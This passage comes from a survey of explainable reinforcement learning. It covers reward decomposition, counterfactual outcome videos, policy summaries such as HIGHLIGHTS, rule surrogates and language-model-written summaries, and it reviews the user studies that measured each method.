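| Lane right | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Difference | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |

The agent goes faster because 8 is more than 7. The bottom row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a *reward difference explanation*. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, it lists

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

for every component. Positive entries are reasons for $a_1$, and negative entries are reasons against it. An interface can draw them as a bar chart.

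With ten or twenty components, the chart becomes hard to read. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. First, add up the disadvantages of the chosen action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

We then add the positive reasons from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds $d$. Here $d = 4$ and the speed advantage alone is 5, so MSX⁺, the set of positive reasons selected, contains only speed.

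A second set, MSX⁻, contains enough disadvantages to show why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. If $v$ is the sum of all the reasons in MSX⁺ except the smallest, MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds $v$. In the example, speed is the only reason in MSX⁺, so $v = 0$ and either disadvantage is enough. The two are equal, so the method breaks the tie by a fixed ordering. The explanation would be "speed, despite the lane change", which is correct but doesn't show how close the decision was.

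The length of the explanation also depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the speed component were split into two, one for reaching a high speed and one for holding it, with advantages of 3 and 2. Neither exceeds 4 alone, so MSX⁺ would contain both. Then $v = 5 - 2 = 3$, and MSX⁻ would contain both disadvantages. The minimal explanation would grow from two reasons to four, even though the agent and its decision would be the same.

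Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the method on Lunar Lander, a simulator in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it. Designers of such tasks often make learning easier by adding *shaping rewards*, which are small rewards for progress. The drQ agent landed safely, but the explanations showed that shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad determined almost all its decisions. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even just above the ground. An engineer would want to know this, because shaping rewards are meant only to help the agent learn to land safely.

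The components also exposed a bug in an agent with the hybrid architecture, which had large positive Q-values for its velocity penalty even though a penalty can never add points. The researchers traced the bug to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates amplified them. The bug would probably have gone unnoticed in the total Q-value, which can legitimately be positive.

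### What the Q-values leave out

A speed value of 6 doesn't show when the agent will collect those points or what will happen on the way. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) learn a separate expected outcome for each future step, for both the chosen action and its alternatives. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) also splits the Q-value by time, then draws a saliency map for the reward expected at a particular step.

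Recovering the events the agent expects is harder. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that Q-values alone do not in general contain this information. Their counterexample is a short game with two routes that each end in a reward of 2. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so an observer who sees a value of 2 for the starting position can't tell which route the agent expects to take.

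During training, the agent learns a "belief map" $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ alongside its Q-values. The map holds the expected discounted number of visits to every future state and action. Each update to a Q-value comes with a matching update to the map, so multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. This is guaranteed for tables that start at zero, but not for neural networks.

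The belief map can differ from what would really happen. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its map gave too much weight to going bust, which explained why the agent stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation from the same hand would show how the game was likely to go, but not the mistaken forecast that led the agent to stop.

### Showing both futures

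Simulation has its own advantage, which is that people can watch it. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, introduced COViz, which shows what the agent did next to what would have happened if it had taken another action. The procedure is:

1. Run the agent in a simulator. At each state, note its best and second-best actions according to its Q-values.
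2. Save the state, force the second-best action, and let the agent follow its normal policy for $k$ steps.
3. Go back to the saved state, take the best action and carry on.
4. Pair each alternative future with the one that actually followed.

For the highway environment, the researchers set $k = 7$. The video shows a red rectangle that starts on top of the agent's car and moves away from it as the two futures diverge. A smaller $k$ would give the futures too little time to separate, while a larger one would mix in the effects of later decisions.

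COViz can show the pair for any state the agent visited, or choose the most informative pairs. To choose, it compares the values of the last states in the two futures:

$$Im(s_i) = \bigl|V(s^p_{i+k}) - V(s^q_{i+k})\bigr|$$

Here $p$ marks the future that follows the agent's own choice, and $q$ marks the future that follows the alternative. If the two futures end in states worth 60 and 45, the importance is 15. If the car swings back into its old lane, the last states are almost the same and the importance is close to zero. Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing states by the gap between the Q-values of the two actions. This worked badly because the agent had a strong incentive to undo the forced action at once in the chosen states, so the two videos looked nearly identical.

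Forcing a single action is therefore a weakness of the method when the agent can easily reverse mistakes. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. Each video also shows only one possible future, whereas a Q-value averages over all possible futures.

### Are two local explanations better than one?

Saliency maps, reward bars and simulated futures provide different information, so a person might benefit from seeing more than one. Two groups of researchers have tested this.

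#### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects each turn. The agent's reward had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. One group saw saliency maps, one saw a bar for each component's Q-value, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game and its score.

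For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the real move with their group's explanation. At the end they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.0123 |
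| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.0858 |

The first two differences are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the third is not. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than the control group. But the paper doesn't report a test comparing both explanations with one alone, so it doesn't establish that adding saliency maps to reward bars helps.

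The written descriptions give some idea of what each explanation contributed. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps. About half the participants saw each type of explanation, so the first result is well above what chance would produce, but the second could easily be a coincidence.

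Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent had strongly negative Q-values for damage to friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to decomposed SARSA. While exploring, the agent sometimes attacked its friends at random, and its Q-values still included the penalty for those attacks after exploration had stopped. The bars showed the Q-values accurately, but the Q-values reflected how the agent behaved during exploration rather than how it behaved afterwards.

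Predictions varied so much between decisions that Anderson and colleagues analysed them case by case. Reward bars helped when the decision involved enemy tanks. Most people expected the agent to attack tanks, but it usually ignored them, and none of its six reward components concerned tanks. At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen.

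The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined (17 times versus 10). *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, adds that people who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. It also notes that the group with both explanations had four times as many saliency maps to look at as the saliency group. Some of the overload may therefore have come from the extra maps rather than from combining the two explanations.

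#### Reward bars and simulated futures

Amitai and colleagues tested the two explanations together against each one alone. They trained three highway agents that received different rewards for speed, lane changes and keeping right. Participants saw four scenes of each agent, chosen by last-state importance, and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized.

In the first study, each of 115 participants saw only one type of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw all three types, each with a different agent. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

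| Explanation | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the combination beat each explanation alone (p < 0.001), and the difference between COViz and reward bars was not significant. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), an earlier version of this work, calls the method "contrastive highlights" and reports that participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent. With three answers to choose from, guessing would score 0.33, so people who saw only the scenes learned almost nothing about the agents' preferences.

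Reward bars alone probably did so poorly on a question about rewards partly because a bar combines how much a reward is worth with how often the agent expects to get it. A small reward for every second in the right-hand lane can add up to a taller bar than a large reward for an occasional lane change. A video can help to separate value from frequency by showing what the car does. Combining the bars with video helped most with an agent whose rewards for keeping right and changing lanes were hard to tell apart by watching its behaviour.

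Practice may explain part of the combination's advantage in the second study, because it always came last, after participants had practised with its parts. The first study did not have this problem. The combined version also showed bars for both actions, while the version with bars alone may have shown them only for the chosen action. If so, the extra bars could account for part of the gain. The advantage also depended on which scenes were used. When Amitai and colleagues sampled scenes by how often they occurred, the three types of explanation did about equally well on informative scenes, and the combination was better only on uninformative ones.

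Participants did not prefer the explanation that helped them most, so choosing one by user preference would probably have led to the wrong choice. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. In the first study, satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups, but the average was highest among people who saw only the scenes, and they got 31% of the answers right.

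### What the method requires

Reward decomposition usually has to be set up before training, because an ordinary agent learns only the total. It also relies on Q-values, which policy gradient methods such as PPO don't produce. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2023) avoid both problems in *CrystalBox* by training a separate network to predict the component returns of a finished policy. They run the policy many times in a simulator on recorded data, sometimes forcing an unusual first action, and record how much reward of each type follows.

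One example is a controller that picks the quality of the next few seconds of streamed video. It chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another with a similar recent history. LIME, a common attribution method, listed the same important inputs both times, namely recent download times, the sizes of the video segments, and the amount of video already buffered. The predicted returns, however, showed that high quality would probably have made the video stall in the first situation but not in the second.

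Patel and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing these predictions with what happens in recordings that were not used to train the network. This tests whether the forecast is correct, but a correct forecast can still differ from what the policy computed when it chose the action. An engineer should prefer the correct forecast for learning an action's consequences, but would need the agent's own Q-values, including their errors, to find out why it made a bad decision. This is possible only if the agent learned Q-values by component.

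Someone also has to choose the components. When the reward already exists as code, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function so that it returns several named parts instead of one number. But van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward can be split in infinitely many ways. The parts can add up to the original reward and still mean nothing to the reader, and a reward computed by a neural network may have no obvious parts.

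Some rewards can barely be split into components. If a chess agent gets 1 point for a win and nothing otherwise, winning is the only component, and the reward bar for each move just shows the agent's estimate of its chance of winning.

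## How can a whole policy be summarised?

Saliency maps, reward bars and simulated futures each explain one decision. A person who has to choose between two agents, or decide when to take over from one, needs to know how an agent behaves across many situations. Watching the agent is a slow way to find out, because most of what it does is uninteresting. A self-driving car may spend an hour in traffic before it meets a situation that good and bad drivers would handle differently.

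A policy summary replaces hours of watching an agent with something short, such as a few video clips, a diagram, a list of rules or a paragraph of text. Every summary leaves out nearly all of the agent's behaviour, so its value depends mostly on the method used to choose what to keep.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, borrowed an idea from sports scouting agencies, which cut a player's games down to a short video. Their algorithm looks for states in which the choice of action makes a large difference. It measures the importance of a state as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

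$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The gap is small when every turn gets a driver home at about the same time, and large when missing a highway exit adds twenty minutes.

With the settings from their Pac-Man experiments, the algorithm works like this:

1. Let the agent play 50 games, and compute the importance of each state as it comes up.
2. Keep a list of $k = 5$ states. Once the list is full, a new state gets in only if it is more important than the least important state on the list, which it replaces.
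3. For each state on the list, save a clip of 40 steps: the 29 before it, the state itself and the 10 after it. This shows how the agent got into the situation and what it did next.
4. After adding a state, wait 50 steps before considering another, so that the clips don't overlap.

As a side effect of the wait, a moderately important state can block a much more important one that comes 20 steps later, after the clip has ended.

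Another problem is that the five most important moments may be nearly identical. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of the algorithm, therefore changes the second step so that a new state can replace only the state on the list that it most resembles. Suppose the list holds four ghost encounters with importance 90, 85, 80 and 75, and one power pill with importance 30. If a new ghost encounter has importance 70, HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pill with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new encounter only with the most similar one on the list and leave the list unchanged, because the new encounter is less important. This method requires a measure of similarity between states, which is easy to define when a state is a short list of numbers and harder when it is an image.

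To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and picked the one they would want to play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random points, and clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent.

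In the second experiment, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips instead of the opening clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Diversity made a significant difference only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents. Participants often explained that choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

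People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise how much it omits.

### Which states count as important?

The importance formula includes the worst action available, which a competent agent would never take. This can change which states reach the summary. Compare two states with four actions each:

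| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.8, 9.7, 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| 6, 3, 3, 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.9 |

In the first state, three of the actions are about equally good and the agent only has to avoid one bad action. In the second, one action is far better than the rest. The first state ranks higher if states are ranked by the gap in value between the best and worst actions, but the second ranks higher if the gap is between the best and second-best. A clip of the first state would probably show the agent doing something unremarkable.

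Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem, which gets worse with more actions because at least one is then nearly always terrible. They suggest the variance of the Q-values as a possible replacement, but in this example it gives the same ranking as the original formula.

Best-minus-second-best can give a dangerous state a low score. If a truck stops dead ahead and the car can escape by swerving either left or right, the two swerves have nearly equal Q-values. The state then scores close to zero, although any other action would be a disaster. Amitai and colleagues also tried this measure for COViz and found it unsatisfactory. The better formula depends on whether the viewer wants to find the disasters that an agent has to avoid (best-minus-worst) or its strong preferences (best-minus-second-best).

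All these formulas use the agent's own Q-values, but a badly trained agent may not give a dangerous action a low value. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Their participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best-trained agent. This fits the concern, although a weak agent also has fewer skills to show.

### Choosing examples for a learner

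In another approach, a good summary is one that lets a person predict what the agent will do in situations the summary doesn't show.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, assumed that people work backwards from behaviour to reward. When a machine does this, it is inverse reinforcement learning. The reward of their simulated car was a weighted sum of five features, including its distance to another car and its acceleration. If $\theta$ is a set of weights and $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ are the drives a viewer has seen, the viewer's belief is

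$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm searches 21,216 traffic situations for the ones that most raise a viewer's belief in the true weights. Suppose the viewer thinks a car is equally likely to be cautious or pushy. Both kinds of car would drive the same way on an empty road, so a clip of that leaves the belief at 50% each. If the clip instead shows the car cutting in front of another, which a pushy car would do 90% of the time and a cautious one 10%, the belief that the car is pushy rises to 90%.

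A perfect reasoner needed only one example, because every other set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different drive. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of an imperfect viewer. In the most successful model, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if those weights would produce a drive that looks clearly different on the road.

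In a test of the models, 161 people saw the chosen examples and then had to pick out the car's drive from four options in new situations. Examples chosen using the best model of an imperfect viewer worked significantly better than the single example chosen for a perfect viewer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than eight drives in random situations (p = 0.23).

The participants' mistakes suggested why. Most interesting situations had two opposite solutions, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it. People who had seen only one solution did worse on the other than people who had seen neither, because they tended to assume the car would always do what they had seen. A summary with examples added until both solutions appeared beat the random drives, but only just (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Simply showing more examples didn't help.

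#### When the assumed learner is the wrong one

People don't have to reason about rewards at all. They could also look for the most similar example and expect the same action, which is a form of imitation learning. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared the two. For a learner $M$, they look for the set $T$ of $k$ states and actions from which $M$ can best reconstruct the policy:

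$$\max_{|T| = k} \; \rho\bigl(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi\bigr)$$

where $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the reconstructed policy and $\rho$ measures its similarity to the original. In simulations, a summary designed for one learner was often useless to the other. These are the shares of correct predictions on nine test states in a grid of coloured tiles:

| Summary chosen for | Learner that imitates | Learner that infers rewards |
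|---|---|---|
| A learner that imitates | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| A learner that infers rewards | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The results with 147 people were less clear. In one task, participants predicted which treatments an agent would choose in an HIV simulator, and 78% said they had matched new patients to similar examples. Participants who saw the imitation summary got 45% right, compared with 33% for the reward summary and 25% for guessing. Some of the difference may be due to layout, since one summary showed separate patient states and the other showed sequences.

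On the coloured grid, the two summaries led to almost the same accuracy, 38% and 37%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy varied much more with how participants reasoned. The 20 people who described inferring rewards got 66% right, while the 11 who described imitation got 27%. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to tile colours.

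Summaries of this kind therefore depend on a guess about how the reader reasons, and the right guess may vary between readers. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) chose HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* partly because that method makes no assumption about how people reason.

#### Learning from wrong examples

Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong answer and ask them to correct it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used this method to teach people the policies of two robots on small grids, one that delivers packages by taxi and one that can pick up a skateboard to save energy. All participants saw the same demonstrations and then answered practice questions. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained its predictions, and a third was shown a wrong route and had to explain and correct the error.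 The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study.

Of the 39 people who took the first test, 30 took a second one 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. Narayan still suggests that explaining and correcting improve retention, because those two groups did slightly better on the second test while the first group did worse. But the difference in the number of correct routes was far from significant (p = 0.59), and one of the groups had only eight people left.

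The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs and only two mainly by imitation. Those who reasoned about rewards generally did better on the tests. Such reasoning may help, or people who understand a policy may just be better able to describe its rewards.

### Graphs, trees and rules

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in the agent's behaviour themselves, whereas an abstract policy graph is meant to show it directly. To build one, we run the policy, sort the states into a few groups, and count how often the agent moves from each group to each other group. For the highway agent, the groups might be "clear road", "blocked" and "changing lane", with an arrow marked 70% from "blocked" to "changing lane".

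*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes these graphs, which Topin and Veloso introduced in 2019, as Markov chains. The next group depends only on the current one, so the graph can show behaviour that never happens. Suppose the car always changes lane when a truck blocks it and always brakes when another car does. If both situations count as "blocked", the graph will suggest that the car chooses at random between braking and changing lane.

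#### Summarising a team

Graphs can also become very large. Boggess and colleagues wanted to summarise teams of robots in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. They first drew a policy graph for each robot and put the graphs side by side. For the largest version of each of four simulated tasks, the graphs together had between 265 and 1,274 nodes, and they still didn't show which robots worked together.

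Their alternative is a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks must come before others. If robot 1 does task A and then task C, and robot 2 does task B and then helps with C, the diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C. It has no arrow between A and B because either could come first. The algorithm goes through each robot's list of tasks. For each task, it makes a new node, or adds the robot's name if the task is already in the diagram, and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task. It then deletes any arrow between two tasks that a longer path already connects.

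The diagrams had 7 to 20 nodes on average. This comparison favours the diagrams, because each one covers one run while the graphs combine 100 runs. In the search-and-rescue task with nine robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

Twenty people then answered questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task. They got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference. But the new summaries also included a table of who did what, a list of ordering rules, and the three most common plans, so the diagrams may not explain the whole difference. Showing the most common plans works only if some plans recur, and none did in the nine-robot task.

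#### Policies that imitate the policy

A surrogate policy summarises a policy in a form that can itself choose actions. For example, a decision tree such as those VIPER produces tests a series of conditions, such as whether the gap ahead is under 10 metres, and then selects an action. The simplest way to train a tree is to record the network's actions in the states it visits and fit the tree to that data. But the tree will make mistakes that take it into states the network never visited, for which it had no training examples.

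DAgger, an algorithm for imitation learning, deals with this by letting the tree act during training. It records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data, and fits the tree again. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses DAgger to train trees that imitate rescue robots.

The usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured the trade-off between fidelity and length for lists of rules. Their method works as follows:

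1. Record about 10,000 steps of the agent's behaviour.
2. Replace each number in the state with a level, such as "low" or "high".
3. For each action, group the states in which the agent took it, and find the levels that the common states in each group share. These are the conditions for that action.
4. Write the conditions out as a sentence, using a template. One example describes when a controller tilts a phone antenna upwards.
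5. Turn the sentences back into rules. Each condition votes for an action with a weight equal to the share of times that the agent took that action when the condition held. The action with the most votes wins.

The last step makes the text testable, because anyone can compare the rules' choices with the agent's. The results below are averages over four tasks:

| Levels per feature | Conditions in the explanation | Agreement with the agent |
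|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 74.7% |
| 3 | 15.7 | 78.5% |
| 5 | 20.3 | 80.2% |
| 7 | 20.6 | 79.4% |

Going from two levels to five raised agreement by about one percentage point for each extra condition, and adding more levels did not raise it further. Terra and colleagues measured agreement on the same recordings they used to produce the rules, so agreement could be lower in new states.

Agreeing with the agent is also different from doing the task well. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, the rules matched 73% of the agent's actions but on average earned only 17% of the highest score in the experiments. A few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole. In the antenna task, higher agreement even went with a lower reward. Rules that agreed with the agent 70% of the time earned a total reward of 10.88, close to the agent's 11.08, while rules that agreed 80% of the time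 earned 10.10. A surrogate can evidently do well by a different method, so its good score is weak evidence that it describes the original agent.

### Summaries written by language models

Twenty conditions joined by "or" are tedious to read. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, use a language model to turn a record of an agent's behaviour into ordinary prose. They tried it on seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles with keys, doors and lava. The procedure has four steps:

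1. Run the agent for 50 episodes. A set of hand-written rules, the captioner, describes each observation and action in words, and a log stores these captions with the reward so far.
2. Put the log into a prompt, together with general instructions, a description of the environment, notes on how to interpret the captions, and instructions for the output.
3. Generate ten drafts with GPT-4 Turbo.
4. Convert each draft into a vector that represents its meaning, average the ten vectors, and keep the draft that is fifth closest to the average.

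The fifth draft is a compromise, because drafts near the average tended to be general and those far from it more specific. But this procedure measures only how typical a draft is, so it could easily miss a mistake that appears in all ten.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students then judged the points they had not made, and 82% of SySLLM's points were correct, again with half credit for partly correct ones. For example, all three judges rejected the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls in neighbouring tiles. The captions record what the agent could see and how it moved, which isn't enough to establish that it was "checking" anything. The students' verdicts are also imperfect, since two minutes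 of video can't confirm or refute every claim about 50 episodes.

One of the seven agents acted at random, to test whether the language model would report a strategy that didn't exist. The model correctly described the behaviour as unstructured.

Admoni and colleagues then compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. The texts were far more popular, and 75.5% of participants thought them better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, text and video did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. For an agent that could see only nearby tiles, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant believed that the text revealed code the agent was using, although the language model had received only captions and rewards.

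#### Invented patterns

Zhang and colleagues show that a language model can describe a strategy that a robot isn't following. Some of their simulated rescue robots explored every room before clearing any rubble, while others cleared rubble as they found it. In certain states, both strategies lead to the same next move. When asked to explain such a move, GPT-4 tended to describe the robot as clearing rubble as it went, probably because people would expect this of a rescue robot. For the robots that explored first, it identified the right strategy in none of 20 cases, even when the prompt included examples of the robot's behaviour. It identified the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases when the prompt instead contained the relevant path through a decision tree trained to imitate the robot.

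Readers may not notice such errors. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to mark false statements in the explanations, and their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. The explanations based on the tree still helped them predict the robot's next move, so an explanation can be useful even when it is partly wrong.

Terra and colleagues give the language model a much smaller role. The model turns the user's question into a database query, and the answer is generated from the template. They had tried three language models for writing the answers, but these left out information and misreported some data. The template's sentences are stiff, but every "low" and "high" in them has an exact threshold, so they can be checked against the data. Checking a SySLLM summary this way would first require a numerical definition of phrases like "unnecessary turns".

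### Do highlights mislead?

In the Pac-Man experiments, ordinary footage misled people more than highlights of five dramatic moments did. This is some evidence against the concern that highlights give a false picture of how an agent usually behaves. Clips from the opening of the game were especially misleading for the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The better agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and some viewers expected these to end its game. Random clips, which show common situations more often than rare ones, also led to worse choices than highlights did.

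But those participants only had to pick the stronger player. They didn't have to judge how often an agent did something, which a highlight video doesn't show. No selection of clips would reveal that the music recommender plays *The Final Countdown* too often. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes based their choice on a single event, and recommend showing how likely each situation is.

Huang and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that selected examples can do harm, since seeing one of two opposite strategies was worse than seeing neither. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV doesn't fully solve this, because it compares states without considering the agent's actions in them. If a car merges ahead in one situation and behind in a very similar one, the algorithm may well keep only one.

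Rare failures are a more serious problem. A failure that happens in one game out of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of occurring in the 50 games that HIGHLIGHTS examines:

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

Even if the state does occur, it needs a high importance score to reach the summary, and that score comes from the agent's own Q-values. If a driving policy doesn't detect a cyclist, its Q-values for braking and carrying on may be almost equal, and the state will score as low as an empty road. HIGHLIGHTS is therefore likely to miss a danger that the agent doesn't recognise, though it can show one that the agent handles badly.

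The other kinds of summary also tend to miss rare failures. SySLLM also uses 50 episodes, so it has the same 5% chance of including the failure in its log. Terra and colleagues' rules agreed with the agent most often when they included only the most common states, up to 70% of each group. Including every state lowered agreement from 67% to 63%, so a designer who aims for the highest fidelity will tend to discard rare cases.

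A partial remedy would be to select clips by what happened, such as a crash or a sudden loss of reward, instead of by the agent's predictions. This would catch failures that the agent did not predict, but only if somebody ran enough simulations for them to occur.

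## Do policy summaries and local attributions complement each other?

Suppose a policy summary, such as a highlight video, shows a Ms. Pac-Man agent turning away from a ghost in all five clips. The viewer learns what the agent does but not why, since the agent might be responding to the ghost or only to its own position in the maze. A local attribution, such as a saliency map of one turn, could suggest which, but it would not show whether the agent usually responds that way. It therefore seems natural to show both.

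Huber and colleagues make this argument in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. The argument shows that policy summaries and local attributions contain different information, but not that people can use both at once. To show that, a study would have to find that people who see both do better than people who see only the more helpful one.

A saliency map applies to a particular state, so anyone who shows one has to choose a state first, and that choice is already a small policy summary. This means no experiment can test local explanations entirely on their own. Huber and colleagues point out that earlier studies of local explanations made this choice implicitly. Anderson and colleagues, for example, picked the decisions in their tank game by hand, so well-chosen situations may account for some of their participants' understanding. The closest option to a neutral baseline is to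 explain states sampled at random from the agent's play.

### Saliency maps on highlight videos

Huber and colleagues used that baseline in a two-by-two experiment. Participants saw either clips sampled at random from 10,000 recorded steps or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw a green saliency map over the video. Every summary had five clips, each showing a chosen state with the ten steps before it and the ten after.

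For this game, the researchers had to change the importance formula to use the gap between the best and second-best Q-values rather than between the best and worst. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine joystick actions, some of which do the same thing, and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. The Q-values of those actions could be arbitrarily low, which made the gap between best and worst meaningless.

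They trained three agents with different rewards. The regular agent learned from the game's score, the power pill agent got points only for eating power pills, and the fear-ghosts agent lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The study recruited 133 people online (134, going by the number of written answers), who did two tasks:

- For each agent, they described its strategy in writing and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it, from a list of six. The researchers scored both against answers they had written in advance.
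- For each pair of agents, they chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, and earned 10 cents for picking the one with the higher average score.

The paper gives some results of the second task as counts out of three and others as fractions. The table shows them all as fractions.

| Average result | Ordinary clips | Ordinary clips and maps | Highlights | Highlights and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
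| Better agent chosen | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Score for choosing objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement:

| Comparison | Choosing the better agent | Choosing objects |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights against ordinary clips, without maps | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Highlights against ordinary clips, with maps | 0.180 | 0.00003 |
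| Adding maps to ordinary clips | 0.062 | 0.965 |
| Adding maps to highlights | 0.307 | 0.514 |

Highlight summaries helped people choose the better agent. Without maps, people who saw highlights chose it 70% of the time, while those who saw ordinary clips chose it 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding maps to the highlights raised the rate by only one percentage point and barely changed the object score.

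Maps had larger effects on ordinary clips, but in opposite directions. They may have helped people choose between agents, yet the object score fell by half. The p-value for the object score is 0.965 because the test was one-sided and could only detect an improvement. A test in the other direction would have given about 0.035. Nobody planned that test, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the catch described above and suggests that a map of an uninformative moment may be worse than no map.

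#### The written descriptions

The best sign that the two explanations complement each other is that people who saw highlights with maps scored 2.13 on average on the written descriptions, compared with 1.50 for highlights alone (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues call this difference marginally significant and note that Anderson and colleagues found a similar p-value for saliency maps, 0.086.

One reason to discount the evidence for a benefit from maps is that the paper reports nine tests for one, including those on satisfaction. If maps had no effect, about one of the nine tests would still give a p-value below 0.1 by chance, and two did.

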